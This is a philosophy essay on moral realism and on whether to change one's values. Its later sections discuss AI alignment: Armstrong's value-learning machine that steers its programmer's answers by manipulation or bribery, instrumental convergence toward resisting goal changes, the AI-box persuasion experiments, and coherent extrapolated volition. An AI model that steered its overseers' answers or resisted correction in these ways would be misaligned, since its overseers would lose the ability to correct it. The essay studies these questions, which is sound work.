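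Geirsson (2005), in *Moral Twin-Earth and Semantic Moral Realism*, thinks Horgan and Timmons's argument fails but that Boyd's account of reference still has serious problems.

### The role that "right" plays

Frank Jackson, in *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), looks for the meaning of moral words in what people believe about morality. A detective can talk about "the thief" before she knows who it is, because she knows that the thief had a key and left by the window. Jackson thinks we know what rightness is in a similar way, through the whole network of ordinary moral opinion, which he calls *folk morality*. It includes beliefs of three kinds:

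- about which acts are right, such as that breaking a promise for fun is not;
- about how moral ideas connect, such as that people don't deserve blame for doing what is right;
- about motivation, such as that people who judge an act right are usually somewhat inclined to do it.

To find out what rightness is, we write out the whole network and replace "right" with X, "fair" with Y, and so on. We then look for the set of properties that makes the network true, or nearly true, when they take the places of the letters. Rightness is the property that takes the place of X. Jackson thinks this will be a natural property, though perhaps a very complicated one.

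Present folk morality is full of conflicts and mistakes, so he uses *mature* folk morality, which is what it would become after people had debated it and resolved its conflicts. This allows for progress and decline. The slaveholding town can be wrong by the standard of the morality its own opinions would develop into, even if all 1,000 people agree today.

But there has to be a single morality for those opinions to mature into. Clara could settle on either of two views about her father's orchard, depending on which friend she heard first, and the same could happen to a community. On the island, Agnes's opinions and Vera's would probably mature into different networks, and different properties would fill the role of "right" in each. Jackson thinks we expect to converge, and that this expectation is part of folk morality and explains why we bother to argue. He accepts that the expectation might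 be false. If it is, moral words would refer to different properties for different communities. *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* therefore lists his theory among those that Horgan and Timmons's argument threatens.

So people's moral conceptions enter Jackson's account twice. Their opinions supply the role that a property has to fill, and their ways of judging and revising opinions determine what that role becomes when it matures. A particular act is right because it has the natural property, whether or not anyone approves of it, so Jackson is not a simple subjectivist. But which property counts depends on what people would come to accept after reflection. One could fix the word "right" rigidly to our own mature morality, as the repaired subjectivist fixed it to our present attitudes, but that morality still could not be fundamentally wrong. If the whole human race were heading towards Vera's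 view of obedience through debate it regarded as excellent, Jackson would have to say that obedience had been right all along. Boyd and Railton would not have to say this, as long as their words kept their reference.

### Changing human nature

Some naturalists base goodness on what kind of creature we are. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Philippa Foot points out that a wolf who eats with the pack but doesn't join the hunt is defective, because wolves live by hunting together. She thinks a person nobody can trust is defective in much the same way, because human beings live by relying on one another's word. On her view, neither defect depends on what the wolf or the person wants.

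*Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* uses a view of this type to answer Horgan and Timmons. "Good" needs a noun, as in "good knife", and we attribute moral goodness to human beings as human beings. A defender can say that if the people on both planets are human, "good human being" sets the same standard on both.

That reply depends on human nature staying the same. Suppose the islanders take a second treatment that changes their needs as well as their feelings. Now they fall ill if they go long without orders, as people do without company, and their children inherit the condition. If an Aristotelian still judges them by the old human standard, they are all defective, even if they are healthy and content and their way of life suits them. If she judges them by the nature they now have, an islander who disobeys is defective, like the wolf who won't hunt. People could then become good specimens by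 changing their nature so that its standard is easy to meet. This resembles the case of the machine that made its programmer crave iron, except that the change affects needs as well as desires.

She could say that the islanders were still human when they chose the treatment and that they chose badly by human standards. That seems the best answer about those islanders. Their grandchildren didn't choose the treatment, so she still has to decide which standard applies to them.

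Boyd came to think that the standard can change, because the needs in the cluster can change while "good" keeps its definition. On this view, goodness has a history like that of a biological species, which can change many of its typical features, and even the mechanisms that keep it separate from other species, while remaining the same species. Obedience could then enter the cluster gradually, and for a long period nobody would be able to say whether it was part of what is good. But people choose their second treatment, unlike species, which don't choose how they evolve. Boyd (1991) discusses Ian Hacking's similar worry that nature alone may not define kinds of people, because people change how they see themselves and behave when we classify them, and our classifications change in response.

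Railton accepts that past choices partly determine a person's interests, but doesn't think this makes interests subjective. A man's weight also depends on his past choices, but he can't lose weight just by wanting to. If the second treatment gives the islanders a need for orders, then giving them orders really does them good, just as an opera ticket would do Mary more good once she loved opera. The first treatment didn't change the islanders' needs, so it didn't change what was right.

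The second treatment itself is harder for Railton to judge. He ties what is good for a person to the interests they have at a particular time, and he leaves aside how interests develop. The islanders have a strong interest in running their own lives the day before the treatment, but not a week later. To compare the interests of different people, Railton has us ask whether it would matter more to us to have one interest satisfied if we were the first person, or the other if we were the second. He thinks we already make a weaker comparison of this kind when we choose between lives that would give us different desires. But he doesn't say whether the interests that the treatment removes should still count afterward.

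### Knowing what is right and not caring

Vera might learn everything that Agnes knew. She could study the history of the word "right", work out that in the diary it refers to meeting people's needs, and agree that Agnes did what was right in that sense. She could still go on obeying the council.

Railton takes a character like this from Hume and calls him Knave. Knave knows what justice is. He can tell just people from those who only appear just, and he uses this ability when he plans whom to cheat. If someone tells him his attitude is unjust, he can agree and ask why that should matter to him without having misunderstood anything.

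Many philosophers think moral facts can't just be natural facts, because a moral fact should give everyone who grasps it some reason to act, and natural facts don't seem to do that. Railton accepts that they don't. He thinks a person's reasons depend on her ends, so Knave may have no reason to be just. But he rejects the claim that a person has a moral obligation only if she has a reason to fulfil it. On his view, Knave's desires don't release him from his obligations, because what he morally ought to do depends on everyone's interests, not just his own.

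Railton compares this to logic. A man might have contradictory beliefs about people he met long ago, in memories he will never use. He may have no good reason to spend weeks searching for the contradiction, but his beliefs are still inconsistent, and logic still applies to him.

A critic could reply that etiquette also applies to people who don't care about it. A rule about which fork to use still applies to a guest who finds it silly, and we don't conclude much from that. Railton answers that the moral point of view is impartial, and that people care a great deal about being able to justify themselves from an impartial point of view. He notes that people have given their lives for religions and ideologies that were said to offer a universal justification. This explains why morality matters more than etiquette to most of us, but not why it should matter to Vera, who has no such concern and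 whose people gave it up centuries ago. A change of values can leave the moral facts unchanged and still remove everything that made people pay attention to them.

Boyd thinks that people who lack sympathy tend to miss moral facts as well as ignore them. We find out how other people are doing largely through sympathy, by imagining ourselves in their place, and the same sympathy makes us care about them. Boyd allows for exceptions, such as con artists who may understand people through a good theory of psychology. If the first treatment dulled the islanders' sympathy, they may no longer notice how frightened a drowning man is. But if Vera notices and doesn't care, Boyd has to agree with Railton that she might have no reason to go.

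Railton thinks we may have to accept this as a limitation of morality. He doubts that anyone would value moral conduct more after seeing proof that it served even the most repugnant person's ends. He would rather change how societies work, so that people more often have reason to do what is right, given the ends they will actually have. One could also try to do this by changing people's ends.

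## Choosing whether to change one's values

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a man who tries to control his own future goals. A young nobleman in nineteenth-century Russia expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will automatically give the land away and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist and a corrupted later self has taken his place.

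If the nobleman, in middle age, asks his wife to revoke the document, Parfit thinks she may feel that he can't release her from her promise, because she made it to someone else. Many readers will side with the young man. But suppose another young nobleman thinks that peasants exist to serve him, fears that age will soften him, and signs a document forbidding himself ever to give land away. He takes the same precaution against the same kind of change. Readers who hope his precaution fails probably sided with the socialist for the peasants' sake, not because they believe that young men may always bind their older selves.

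### Whose values should judge the change?

To decide whether to bind himself, each nobleman could consult his present values, the values he expects to have later, a mixture of the two, or the moral facts. Suppose that both men expect their values to change, and that the peasants ought to have the land.

| Standard | The socialist who expects to harden | The landlord who expects to soften |
|---|---|---|
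| Present values | Bind himself | Bind himself |
| Later values | Stay free | Stay free |
| A weighting of both | Depends on the weights | Depends on the weights |
| The moral facts | Bind himself | Stay free |

Only the moral facts distinguish the two men, and each of them is sure that the facts are on his side.

C. S. Lewis thought that a person who could choose her own values would have no basis for choosing. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), he imagined a generation able to give its descendants any conscience it liked. He argued that its sense of duty couldn't guide the choice, because that sense of duty would be among the things it was evaluating. Joe Carlsmith replies that a person can use her current values to decide whether to change them. If asked whether to stop loving joy and start loving cruelty, she can refuse because she loves joy and doesn't want a crueller world. This seems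 a good answer to the murder pill, but it is less helpful where a person's values are still forming. Carlsmith points out that a small child may have no settled values by which to approve or disapprove of being taught to share, and he thinks that adults' values also remain partly unformed.

It is awkward to judge a choice by one's later values when the choice determines what those values will be. In *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), Krister Bykvist considers someone who knows that she will prefer being single if she marries and being married if she stays single. Bykvist thinks her attitude toward the life she does not lead is irrelevant. Suppose that if she marries, she will rate marriage at 4 out of 10 and single life at 6, and if she stays single, she will rate single life at 3 and marriage at 7. On his view, she should marry, because she would rate married life at 4 while living it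 and single life at only 3 while living it.

This gives her an answer, provided the two women she might become use the scale in the same way. But it also gives her a reason to become someone easily pleased. Bykvist is also writing about prudence, which is a poor guide for the nobleman, because a cheerful landlord might rate his own life at 9 while his peasants go hungry.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person should give some weight to the values of her past, present and future selves, and choose the option with the highest weighted average. Suppose that the young socialist scores giving the land away at 10 and keeping it at 0, while the landlord he will become scores giving it away at 2 and keeping it at 8. If we leave out his past selves, he should give the land away if his present values have more than three-eighths of the weight. But Pettigrew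 leaves people considerable freedom in setting the weights, and the young man and the landlord would each want to give the other's values very little.

L. A. Paul doubts that people can supply such scores. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she argues that someone who has never had a child can't know what it will be like for her, and that having one may also change what she cares about. She therefore can't work out how good parenthood would be by imagining it. Parents may tell her that they are delighted, but they are judging by values they gained by becoming parents. Paul suggests that she can still choose rationally by asking whether she wants to discover what that life is like and who she would become. Wanting to find out may be a good reason to have a child, but it is a weak reason for the nobleman to let his ideals go, since the peasants would be worse off.

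Agnes Callard thinks it is misleading to picture a change of values as a single choice between two sets of them. In *Aspiration* (2018), she discusses people who work for years towards a value they understand only vaguely. A student who enrols in a music class because she hopes to love classical music doesn't love it yet, so her reason for going can't be that she loves it, and she doesn't go only for the credits. She has what Callard calls a *proleptic* reason, one she knows she understands badly and expects to understand better later. She therefore treats her later self as a better judge of music than she is now.

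This account describes many good changes more accurately than the others do, and it explains how someone can welcome a change in her ultimate values without merely swapping one set for another. It suits a naturalist well, because there is something for the student to get better at seeing. If the music is valuable for the student only because of attitudes she doesn't have yet, a subjectivist has to explain what she dimly grasps. The account can also fit bad changes, since a young man who joins a gang may sense that he doesn't yet appreciate what the older members appreciate.

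### Caring about what is right, and caring about honesty

A person who can't tell which values are right may still want to have the right ones. In *The Moral Problem*, Michael Smith distinguishes this wish from caring about particular things that are in fact right. Suppose Hanna cares about honesty for its own sake. Joel wants to do whatever is right, and is honest because he believes honesty is right. Philosophers call Joel's motive *de dicto*, because it concerns whatever fits the description "right", and Hanna's *de re*, because it concerns honesty itself.

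Smith thinks that good people are like Hanna. They care directly about honesty, justice, and the welfare of their children and friends. In Smith's view, a man who cared about his children only because it was right to would have made a fetish of morality. Smith uses this point against philosophers who think that moral judgements don't motivate anyone by themselves. If an argument convinces a good person who has always been a libertarian that she ought to vote for the social democrats, she will normally come to want to vote for them. Smith argues that his opponents can explain this change only by attributing to her a standing desire to do whatever is right, which is the desire he finds unattractive.

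The desire is more attractive when someone offers to change a person's values. Suppose a teacher whom Hanna and Joel both admire runs a year-long course, and tells them that most of his students leave it less attached to honesty and more attached to kindness. Joel wants to know whether the students end up closer to the truth about right and wrong. If he thinks they do, he can enrol without regret. Hanna thinks about the lies she would tell afterwards. By her present values, the course would do harm even if it made her very kind.

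But bad teachers can mislead Joel. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes that he is doing wrong by helping Jim, who has escaped from slavery. He resolves to turn Jim in, then finds he can't. Jonathan Bennett made the case famous among philosophers in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974). Huck's sympathy for Jim was a better guide than his moral opinions. If he had cared only about doing whatever was right, he would have handed Jim over, because everyone he respected had taught him that this was right.

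Most people have both motives, so they can be torn about an offered change even when they agree with everything the teacher says in its favor.

### What reflection is worth

A small calculation shows how much depends on the motive. Joel is 60% confident that honesty-first values (V) are right and 40% confident that kindness-first values (V*) are. The year of study has a 90% chance of leaving him with the right values, whichever those are. That figure is assumed for the example, and the actual reliability of people's reflection is an empirical question. He can act on V now, or study first and act on the values he has at the end.

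| | V is right (0.6) | V* is right (0.4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance of acting on the right values** | | | |
| Act now | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Study first | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| **Chance of acting on V** | | | |
| Act now | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Study first | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.58 |

Joel wants to act on the right values, so he compares 0.9 with 0.6 and enrols. Hanna may have the same opinions about which values are likely to be right, but if she wants people to act on V, she compares 0.58 with 1 and stays at home.

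A naturalist can easily use Joel's comparison, since she thinks there is already a fact about which values are right and the study is a way of finding it out. An idealising subjectivist can sometimes use it too. Suppose the right values for Joel are the ones he would reach after an idealisation far longer and more careful than anyone could complete. His 60% is then his confidence that he would end up with V, and the year of study is an imperfect forecast of the result. He can forecast badly, just as he could misjudge a natural fact.

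The comparison fails if the year of study *is* the idealisation. Whatever values Joel had at the end would then be right for him by definition, so studying would score 1. A year with hypnotists would also score 1 if the theory counted that as the idealisation. The comparison also fails if Joel's reflection is path dependent, as Clara's was about the orchard, because there is no result yet to forecast and the 90% has no meaning. So the subjectivist needs a standard that is already settled and that differs from the reflection Joel could undertake.

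Joel must also be free to ignore an unreliable study, because advice he can disregard never lowers his chance of acting on the right values, whereas a change in his values can. Suppose that the study were right only 55% of the time. If its result favored V*, he should still think V more likely, by 55% to 45%, and if he were sensible he would go on acting on V. His chance of acting on the right values would stay at 0.6. But if the study changed his values, he would act on its result whatever it was, and his chance would fall to 0.55.

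### Free information

I. J. Good, a British statistician, proved a general result about advice of this kind in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). If information costs nothing, a person who looks at it before choosing can expect to do at least as well as one who chooses without it. She can expect to do better if there is any chance that the information would change her choice. The proof depends on a simple inequality:

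If she makes the best choice after seeing the result, her average score is at least as high as it would be with the best single choice made beforehand.

This is because someone who looks can always ignore what she sees and make the choice she would have made anyway. She chooses differently only when what she sees shows that another option is better.

Suppose the socialist nobleman could give the land either to individual families or to the village as a whole. One option would leave the peasants well fed, which he scores at 10, and the other would leave them barely better off, which he scores at 4. He has no idea which is which. If he chooses now, he can expect 7. If he first spends a free summer on the estates and learns the answer, he can expect 10, so the summer is worth 3 to him.

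Good's theorem assumes that a person interprets what she sees correctly, that looking doesn't alter the facts, and that she will choose afterwards by her present values. The last assumption is doubtful for the nobleman, because he might also learn on the estates how pleasant it is to collect rents. If he comes home wanting to keep the land, the result scores 0 by his present values. If the chance of that is 10%, the summer's expected score is 9 and he should still go. If the chance is above 30%, the expected score is below 7, and by his present values he should choose now, without visiting the estates.

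A better option is to sign a document that obliges him to give the land away but leaves him free to decide who gets it. Then he can spend the summer on the estates and expect 10, because he can use what he learns about farming to choose the recipients, even if the rents change his ideals.

Joel doesn't need a document, because his ultimate aim is always to act on the right values. Discovering that V* is right therefore gives him information. As long as he can weigh the teacher's advice without being controlled by it, Good's theorem applies to moral inquiry just as it applies to a summer on a farm. The theorem doesn't give Hanna the same assurance, because the inquiry may replace the values she was going to use to act on the results.

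### Steering what one will come to value

An agent designed to learn the right values may still interfere with the learning process. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, shows how this can happen with a machine that learns its values by asking people. In his example, borrowed from an Eddie Izzard comedy sketch, the machine can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It assigns equal probability to cakes and deaths being the right thing to produce, and it can ask its programmer which is right. It gets one point per cake if cakes are right, or one point per death if deaths are.

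| How the machine reasons | Ask | Don't ask |
|---|---|---|
| It judges what it will do later by its present 50–50 odds | 1 | 1.5 |
| It judges what it will do later by what it will have learned | 2 | 1.5 |
| The same, but it foresees that the answer will be "cake" | 1 | 1.5 |

If the machine doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, because a 50% chance of three points is worth more than a 50% chance of one. In the top row, it refuses to ask because it counts a cake as worth only half a point, even though it would bake one only after learning that cakes are right. This is close to Hanna's reasoning, but Armstrong treats it as a mistake in a machine that is supposed to be learning. In the middle row, the machine doesn't make this mistake, so it asks.

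The bottom row is more troubling. The machine has worked out that its programmer will say "cake", but its odds stay at 50–50 until it asks, so it doesn't ask and causes the deaths. If it could make three cakes or cause one death, it would give up something to get the answer. Armstrong lists subtler ways a machine could steer the answer: asking when people are tired, phrasing the question ambiguously, choosing the version of a moral puzzle that tends to produce the answer it prefers, or bribing somebody.

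His remedy is a condition he calls *conservation of expected ethics*. Whatever the machine does, the probability it now gives to a set of values being correct must equal the average of the probabilities it expects to give later. It may expect to change its mind, but not in a direction it can predict. So if it knows that the answer will be "cake", it must already favour cake.

Even this condition is not enough. Suppose the machine can make three of either cakes or deaths but only one of the other, and won't find out which is easier until just before it acts. A reliable source will tell it that the right thing is whichever is harder to make. Cake and death are still equally likely to be right, so the condition holds, but the machine's expected value is 1 if it listens and 1.5 if it doesn't. Armstrong therefore requires the equality to hold given any further fact, such as the fact that deaths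 are easier to cause. Once the machine knows it will be told "deaths are wrong if they are easy", it must already believe this, so it gains nothing by not listening.

A person who treats moral reflection as evidence has a reason to meet this condition even if no one imposes it. Suppose a man refuses to visit a slaughterhouse because he is sure it would make him a vegetarian. If he thinks the visit would show him that eating meat is wrong, he should already think so, and staying away doesn't protect his current opinion. If he thinks it would only upset him, he can consistently stay away. Bas van Fraassen's *reflection principle*, which Armstrong cites, says roughly that someone who knows what she will believe later should believe it now. The principle has exceptions, such as beliefs caused by drugs. A man who says the visit would only upset him is in effect claiming an exception, so he can't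 also regard the visit as a way of learning what is right.

But if the programmer's answer *makes* something right, there is no prior moral truth for the machine to anticipate, and it can bring about whichever moral truth is easiest to satisfy. An agent that thinks the outcome of its reflection determines what is right therefore always has an incentive to steer that reflection, unless some rule fixes the reflection in advance. Armstrong takes no position on moral realism. He admits that he doesn't know how to build a machine that meets his condition, and that the condition may be too strong to be useful.

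He also describes a machine that is indifferent to whether its values change. Suppose it expects 10 points if it keeps its present values and 50 if it acquires new ones. If its values change, the machine's scoring rule subtracts the 50 it expected from the new values and adds the 10 it expected from the old. It expects 10 either way, so it has no reason to block the change or speed it up. Before the change, it plans as if its present values would last forever.

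That property is useful in a machine whose builders may need to correct it, but it would be strange in a person. An indifferent nobleman wouldn't sign anything to protect the peasants from his later self. He would be a sincere socialist until his ideals faded and then a sincere landlord. He would also give up anything his later self might care about for a tiny gain now. Armstrong accepts this as a consequence of the design.

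### Changes approved one at a time

The nobleman's ideals may fade in stages that each look reasonable. Suppose he first comes to think that the peasants need schools and drained fields more than title deeds, and that he should run the estates for their benefit. The young socialist could approve of becoming this reformer. After some years, the reformer comes to think that a well-run estate needs a master whose authority nobody questions, and he approves of becoming a landlord who values order above all, which would have appalled the young socialist. Toby Ord raised this pattern with Yudkowsky when he asked whether two good changes could make a bad one.

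A series of changes in values can leave someone worse off by his original values, even if he approves of each change when he makes it. Suppose a young man rates staying as he is at 10, becoming a reformer at 12 and becoming a landlord at 3. If he would remain a reformer, the first change would be an improvement. But if he foresees that the reformer would choose to become a landlord, he should rate the first change at 3 and refuse it. His rating of 12 doesn't account for what the reformer would later choose. He could also accept the first change after signing a document that prevents the second, though the reformer might resent it.

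Perhaps the young man should defer to the reformer, who knows more about farming and has met the peasants. If he approves of the reformer as a better judge of what is right, he has some reason to trust the reformer's approval of the landlord. But that trust should weaken with each further change. If each self has a 90% chance of being right that the next change is an improvement, and the judgements are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 81% after two changes and about 35% after ten. Someone could therefore reasonably trust each change and still doubt the values they end up with.

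The steps can also come very quickly. One of Yudkowsky's readers cited experiments in which Yudkowsky played an artificial intelligence confined to a box and tried to persuade people to let it out. Two people let it out after being adamant that they wouldn't. The reader supposed that they would have considered this a moral failure beforehand, but that by the end they thought they were doing right. Yudkowsky kept the conversations private, so outsiders can't check whether each step was a good argument.

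Yudkowsky replied to Ord that such a pattern is what progress looks like. A naturalist can agree that it sometimes is, and add that whether a given case was progress depends on the landlord's effect on the peasants. An idealising subjectivist has to judge the change by the young man's original rules for revising his values. If each step is acceptable under those rules because it followed from an argument, the young man may end up with the landlord's view, and the subjectivist must call that an improvement. If the rules also require that the young man could have accepted the end point at the start, he will not end up with the landlord's view, but the rules will exclude some real discoveries as well as corruptions.

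### Protecting one's goals

If people are always likely to judge a change in their values by the values they already have, one might expect them to resist nearly all such changes. Writers on artificial intelligence have extended this claim to rational agents in general. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) credits Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom with the leading statements of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that certain means are useful for almost any end. Protecting one's final goals seems to be one such means. A machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible will make fewer if someone changes that goal, so it will normally try to prevent the change.

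Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized the argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) and looked for situations where it fails. They concluded that an agent's ability to modify itself is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects and uses its current goal to evaluate the future. An agent that scored each future moment by whatever goal it had at that moment would have a motive to make itself want something easy, like the machine that made its programmer crave iron. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow considers an agent whose desires are chosen at random and finds that rationality still biases it towards preserving them, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

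*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes an exception, in which an agent changes its goals so that it will always honour contracts. Others will then make deals with it that they wouldn't have made before, which may help it achieve its original goals.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, raise a more basic objection. Instrumental rationality is taking suitable means to one's ends. They argue that an agent who abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to a goal it has at the time. In their example, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. Nobody offers her any on Monday, and that night she gives up the goal. A friend offers her cake on Tuesday and she declines, but she no longer has the goal, so she never fails to pursue a goal she has at the time.

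In an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a critic replied with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and the wall will stay half painted. She knows this and doesn't press it. The critic argues that keeping the goal is a means to painting the wall, just as buying the paint is, and that Marian is irrational at the moment she decides against the button because she still wants the wall to be blue and her choice will prevent it.

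Southan and colleagues anticipate this reply. They agree that Marian would be irrational to throw away her brushes on the first day, but they think that giving up the goal itself is a special case, because afterwards the unpainted wall is not a failure by any standard she still has. One might support them by pointing out that people can often avoid irrationality by giving up a goal. For example, a smoker who intends to quit, but won't do anything that quitting requires, can become consistent either by doing those things or by dropping the intention.

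Parfit distinguishes desires that are conditional on their own persistence from desires that are not. A man who wants to swim when the moon rises may want this only if he still feels like swimming by then, and if the desire passes, he has lost nothing. Ronya's appetite for cake is probably of this kind, which makes her case persuasive. The young socialist, by contrast, wants the peasants to have the land whether or not he goes on wanting it, so losing his ideals threatens what he wants now. Marian's case is convincing if she wants the wall to be blue in the same unconditional way. For unconditional desires, the critic seems to be right, and the fact that the failure comes later doesn't excuse someone who foresees it.

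Even if Southan and colleagues are right about what rationality forbids, their conclusion is narrow. They claim only that an agent who gives up a goal isn't irrational for doing so. In the discussion, Southan says that preserving a goal is usually useful for achieving it, and that the paper makes no prediction about what agents will do. An agent built to choose whatever scores best by its current goal will keep protecting that goal, even if giving it up wouldn't be irrational.

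Southan also allows that an agent might have other reasons to protect a goal. Someone who believes that an act is wrong may have a reason to avoid becoming a person who will do it. The socialist's best reason for signing is of this kind, since he thinks that the peasants have a claim to the land and will still have it when he no longer sympathizes with them. The landlord who fears growing soft can give a similar reason, but he is mistaken about the claim, as a naturalist can point out.

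Joel has the least to protect, because he can give up honesty or kindness as long as he keeps his wish to do what is right. But suppose he finds out that he is easily talked into things, and that he would act rightly more often if he loved honesty, as Hanna does, and stopped asking whether it was right. To fulfil his wish, he should then become like Hanna and give that wish up. Afterwards he would turn down the teacher's course even when the teacher was right.

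## Extrapolating morality

Hanna and Joel had to decide whether to let a teacher change them. Someone who wants to help another person can also leave her as she is and try *extrapolation*, which means working out what a person's or a group's values would become under stated conditions. People do this every day on a small scale. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) describes a man named Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. If a friend who knows the diamond is in box B says that Fred really wants box B, everyone will understand what she means.

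It is much harder to say what Fred would want after fifty more years of thought, or what everybody alive would want. Anyone who tries has to settle five things:

1. whose values go in;
2. the date at which to take them;
3. which changes to simulate;
4. how to combine the results;
5. what to do if the results disagree.

Mary's case depended mainly on the date, and Clara's on which changes to simulate. When the values come from billions of people, the other choices matter just as much.

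### Coherent extrapolated volition

In his paper, Yudkowsky proposes a goal for an extremely capable AI. He assumes that somebody has already learned how to make such a machine pursue a chosen goal, which he considers the harder problem, and that the machine can model human minds well enough to predict them.

The machine starts with the values of everybody alive when it is switched on. It predicts what these people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". Yudkowsky includes the last condition because someone who reflected alone in a padded cell would miss any benefit of talking with others. To illustrate the third condition, he supposes that Fred decides to murder Steve. Fred says he is doing it because Steve is dangerous, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing,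 and he hopes one day to hate nobody. If the machine predicts that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, it excludes the murder from its account of what Fred wants.

Some of these predictions are more trustworthy than others, and Yudkowsky proposes three rough measures. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when there is a 30% chance that Fred will want a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when Fred wouldn't want the banana if he got it but would complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to Fred as he is now.

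To combine the predictions, the machine looks for wishes that many people would share strongly and without muddle. Unlike in a majority vote, a strong, settled wish of 10% of people might block a weak, muddled preference of 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted to require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could follow. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have. Within two days he doubted whether to build such rules in from the start, because people who must compromise on everything can hardly get rid of the rule requiring compromise.

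If people's wishes don't cohere, the machine must leave the matter open for people to decide, call a programmer or shut itself down, rather than guess. Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may turn out not to want anything in the required sense. If the wishes do cohere, the machine uses them to find out what should replace it, which might be a different way of extrapolating, a constitution, or no AI at all. In an online message that June, Yudkowsky explained that the extrapolated wish would decide what the machine's own program should be, rather than being something outside the machine that it tries to satisfy.

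### Running the arguments in every order

Clara sells or keeps her father's orchard depending on which friend she hears first. Yudkowsky recognised this problem in his 2008 exchange with Ord. He thought that people who give each other valid arguments needn't worry much about the order, but that the builder of a very intelligent machine must, because the machine could search an enormous number of sequences for one that leads to a convenient conclusion. He therefore suggested running the arguments in all orders and comparing the results to see where they cohere.

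For Clara, half the runs end with her selling the orchard and half with her keeping it, but none end with the trees rotting. The machine would learn that she doesn't want the trees to rot, but not whether to sell.

One of Yudkowsky's readers asked which changes should be included, and whether hitting someone with an iron rod counts as an argument. The objection is fair, because the proposal removes the need to choose an order of arguments but still requires someone to choose which arguments to include.

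The choice of arguments matters even more if the machine settles disagreements between runs by counting them. Suppose Clara's first friend words the argument from feeling in three different ways, and the machine treats these as three arguments. There are now four arguments, and whichever comes first determines what she thinks. If every order is equally likely, the argument from the promise comes first a quarter of the time, so Clara sells in 75% of the runs, even though nothing about her has changed and no new consideration has come up. Requiring unanimity is safer, because rewording can't turn a split into full agreement, but a machine that requires it will often give her no answer.

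### When to start

Tom McCabe imagined an outside power making everyone enjoy murder. One reader took up this case and asked whether an AI should calculate people's values once, when it starts, or recalculate them as people change. The reader couldn't find the answer in Yudkowsky's 2004 paper. The paper bases the starting procedure on people alive at the time, and Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, also refers to what "currently existing humans" would want. But the procedure can change if people's extrapolated wish is to change it, and they may want it to keep following their values over time. The reader added that the AI might then help McCabe's murderers if no argument could change their minds.

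How much the date matters depends on how good the extrapolation is. A machine that started in the slaveholding town but could predict the effect of the abolitionist's arguments might condemn slavery before she had spoken to anyone. If every careful extrapolation from 1800 or from today ended with the same values, nobody would need to choose between the dates. Getting the date right therefore matters most for people who doubt that values converge.

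Recalculating lets a machine correct its predictions against what people come to think. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that any statement of values becomes dangerous once it stops changing in response to the life it governs, because a powerful AI changes that life. For example, designers might define "consent" as a user's explicit approval. Once the AI has become part of people's lives and won their trust, they approve things they would never have approved before. The old definition doesn't distinguish this approval from unmanipulated consent.

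Spizzirri's example also shows the risk of recalculating. A machine that keeps taking its standard from people who trust it has helped to shape that standard. He knows that new data isn't enough, and he describes retraining on new preferences, the usual practice, as replacing one "dead snapshot" with a fresher one. He wants a system whose values develop through continuing involvement with people, so that its concepts can change along with its data. He admits that it's an open question whether anyone can build one.

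A naturalist can handle changes in values over time more easily than an idealising subjectivist can. She can treat what people thought in 1800, what they think now and what they will think later as evidence of different quality about the same facts. If an outside power reprogrammed everyone to love murder, she could ignore their new opinion, since the reprogramming had nothing to do with what murder does to its victims. An idealising subjectivist has to find a rule in the starting values that excludes the reprogramming, so it matters a great deal whose values those were and when someone recorded them.

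Choosing whose values the machine extrapolates raises a similar problem. If it had started in 1800 with the values of those allowed to vote, slaves would have had no say. Yudkowsky includes all living humans and would let their extrapolated wishes decide whether to include chimpanzees. He prefers one shared extrapolation to a separate one for each person partly because of infants. A six-month-old's mind contains no plan for becoming an ordinary adult, so extrapolating it alone might produce something very strange. He also argues that a group could later choose to let each individual go their own way, whereas separate individuals would have no way to rewrite the rules between them. The naturalist will still object to making chimpanzees' inclusion depend on human wishes, because if their suffering matters, it mattered before any human agreed to count it.

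### Asking for what is right

Builders who want the machine to do what is morally right, regardless of people's wishes, could write a moral theory into its program. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, explain why that would be reckless. They imagine a genie who will return in fifty years, take whatever moral principles you supply and enforce them exactly, everywhere, forever. If you tell it that only pleasure matters, it fills the universe with tiny minds that repeat one intensely pleasant experience. If you tell it to minimise human suffering, it painlessly kills everyone. They think every moral theory philosophers have proposed so far would produce some result we don't want.

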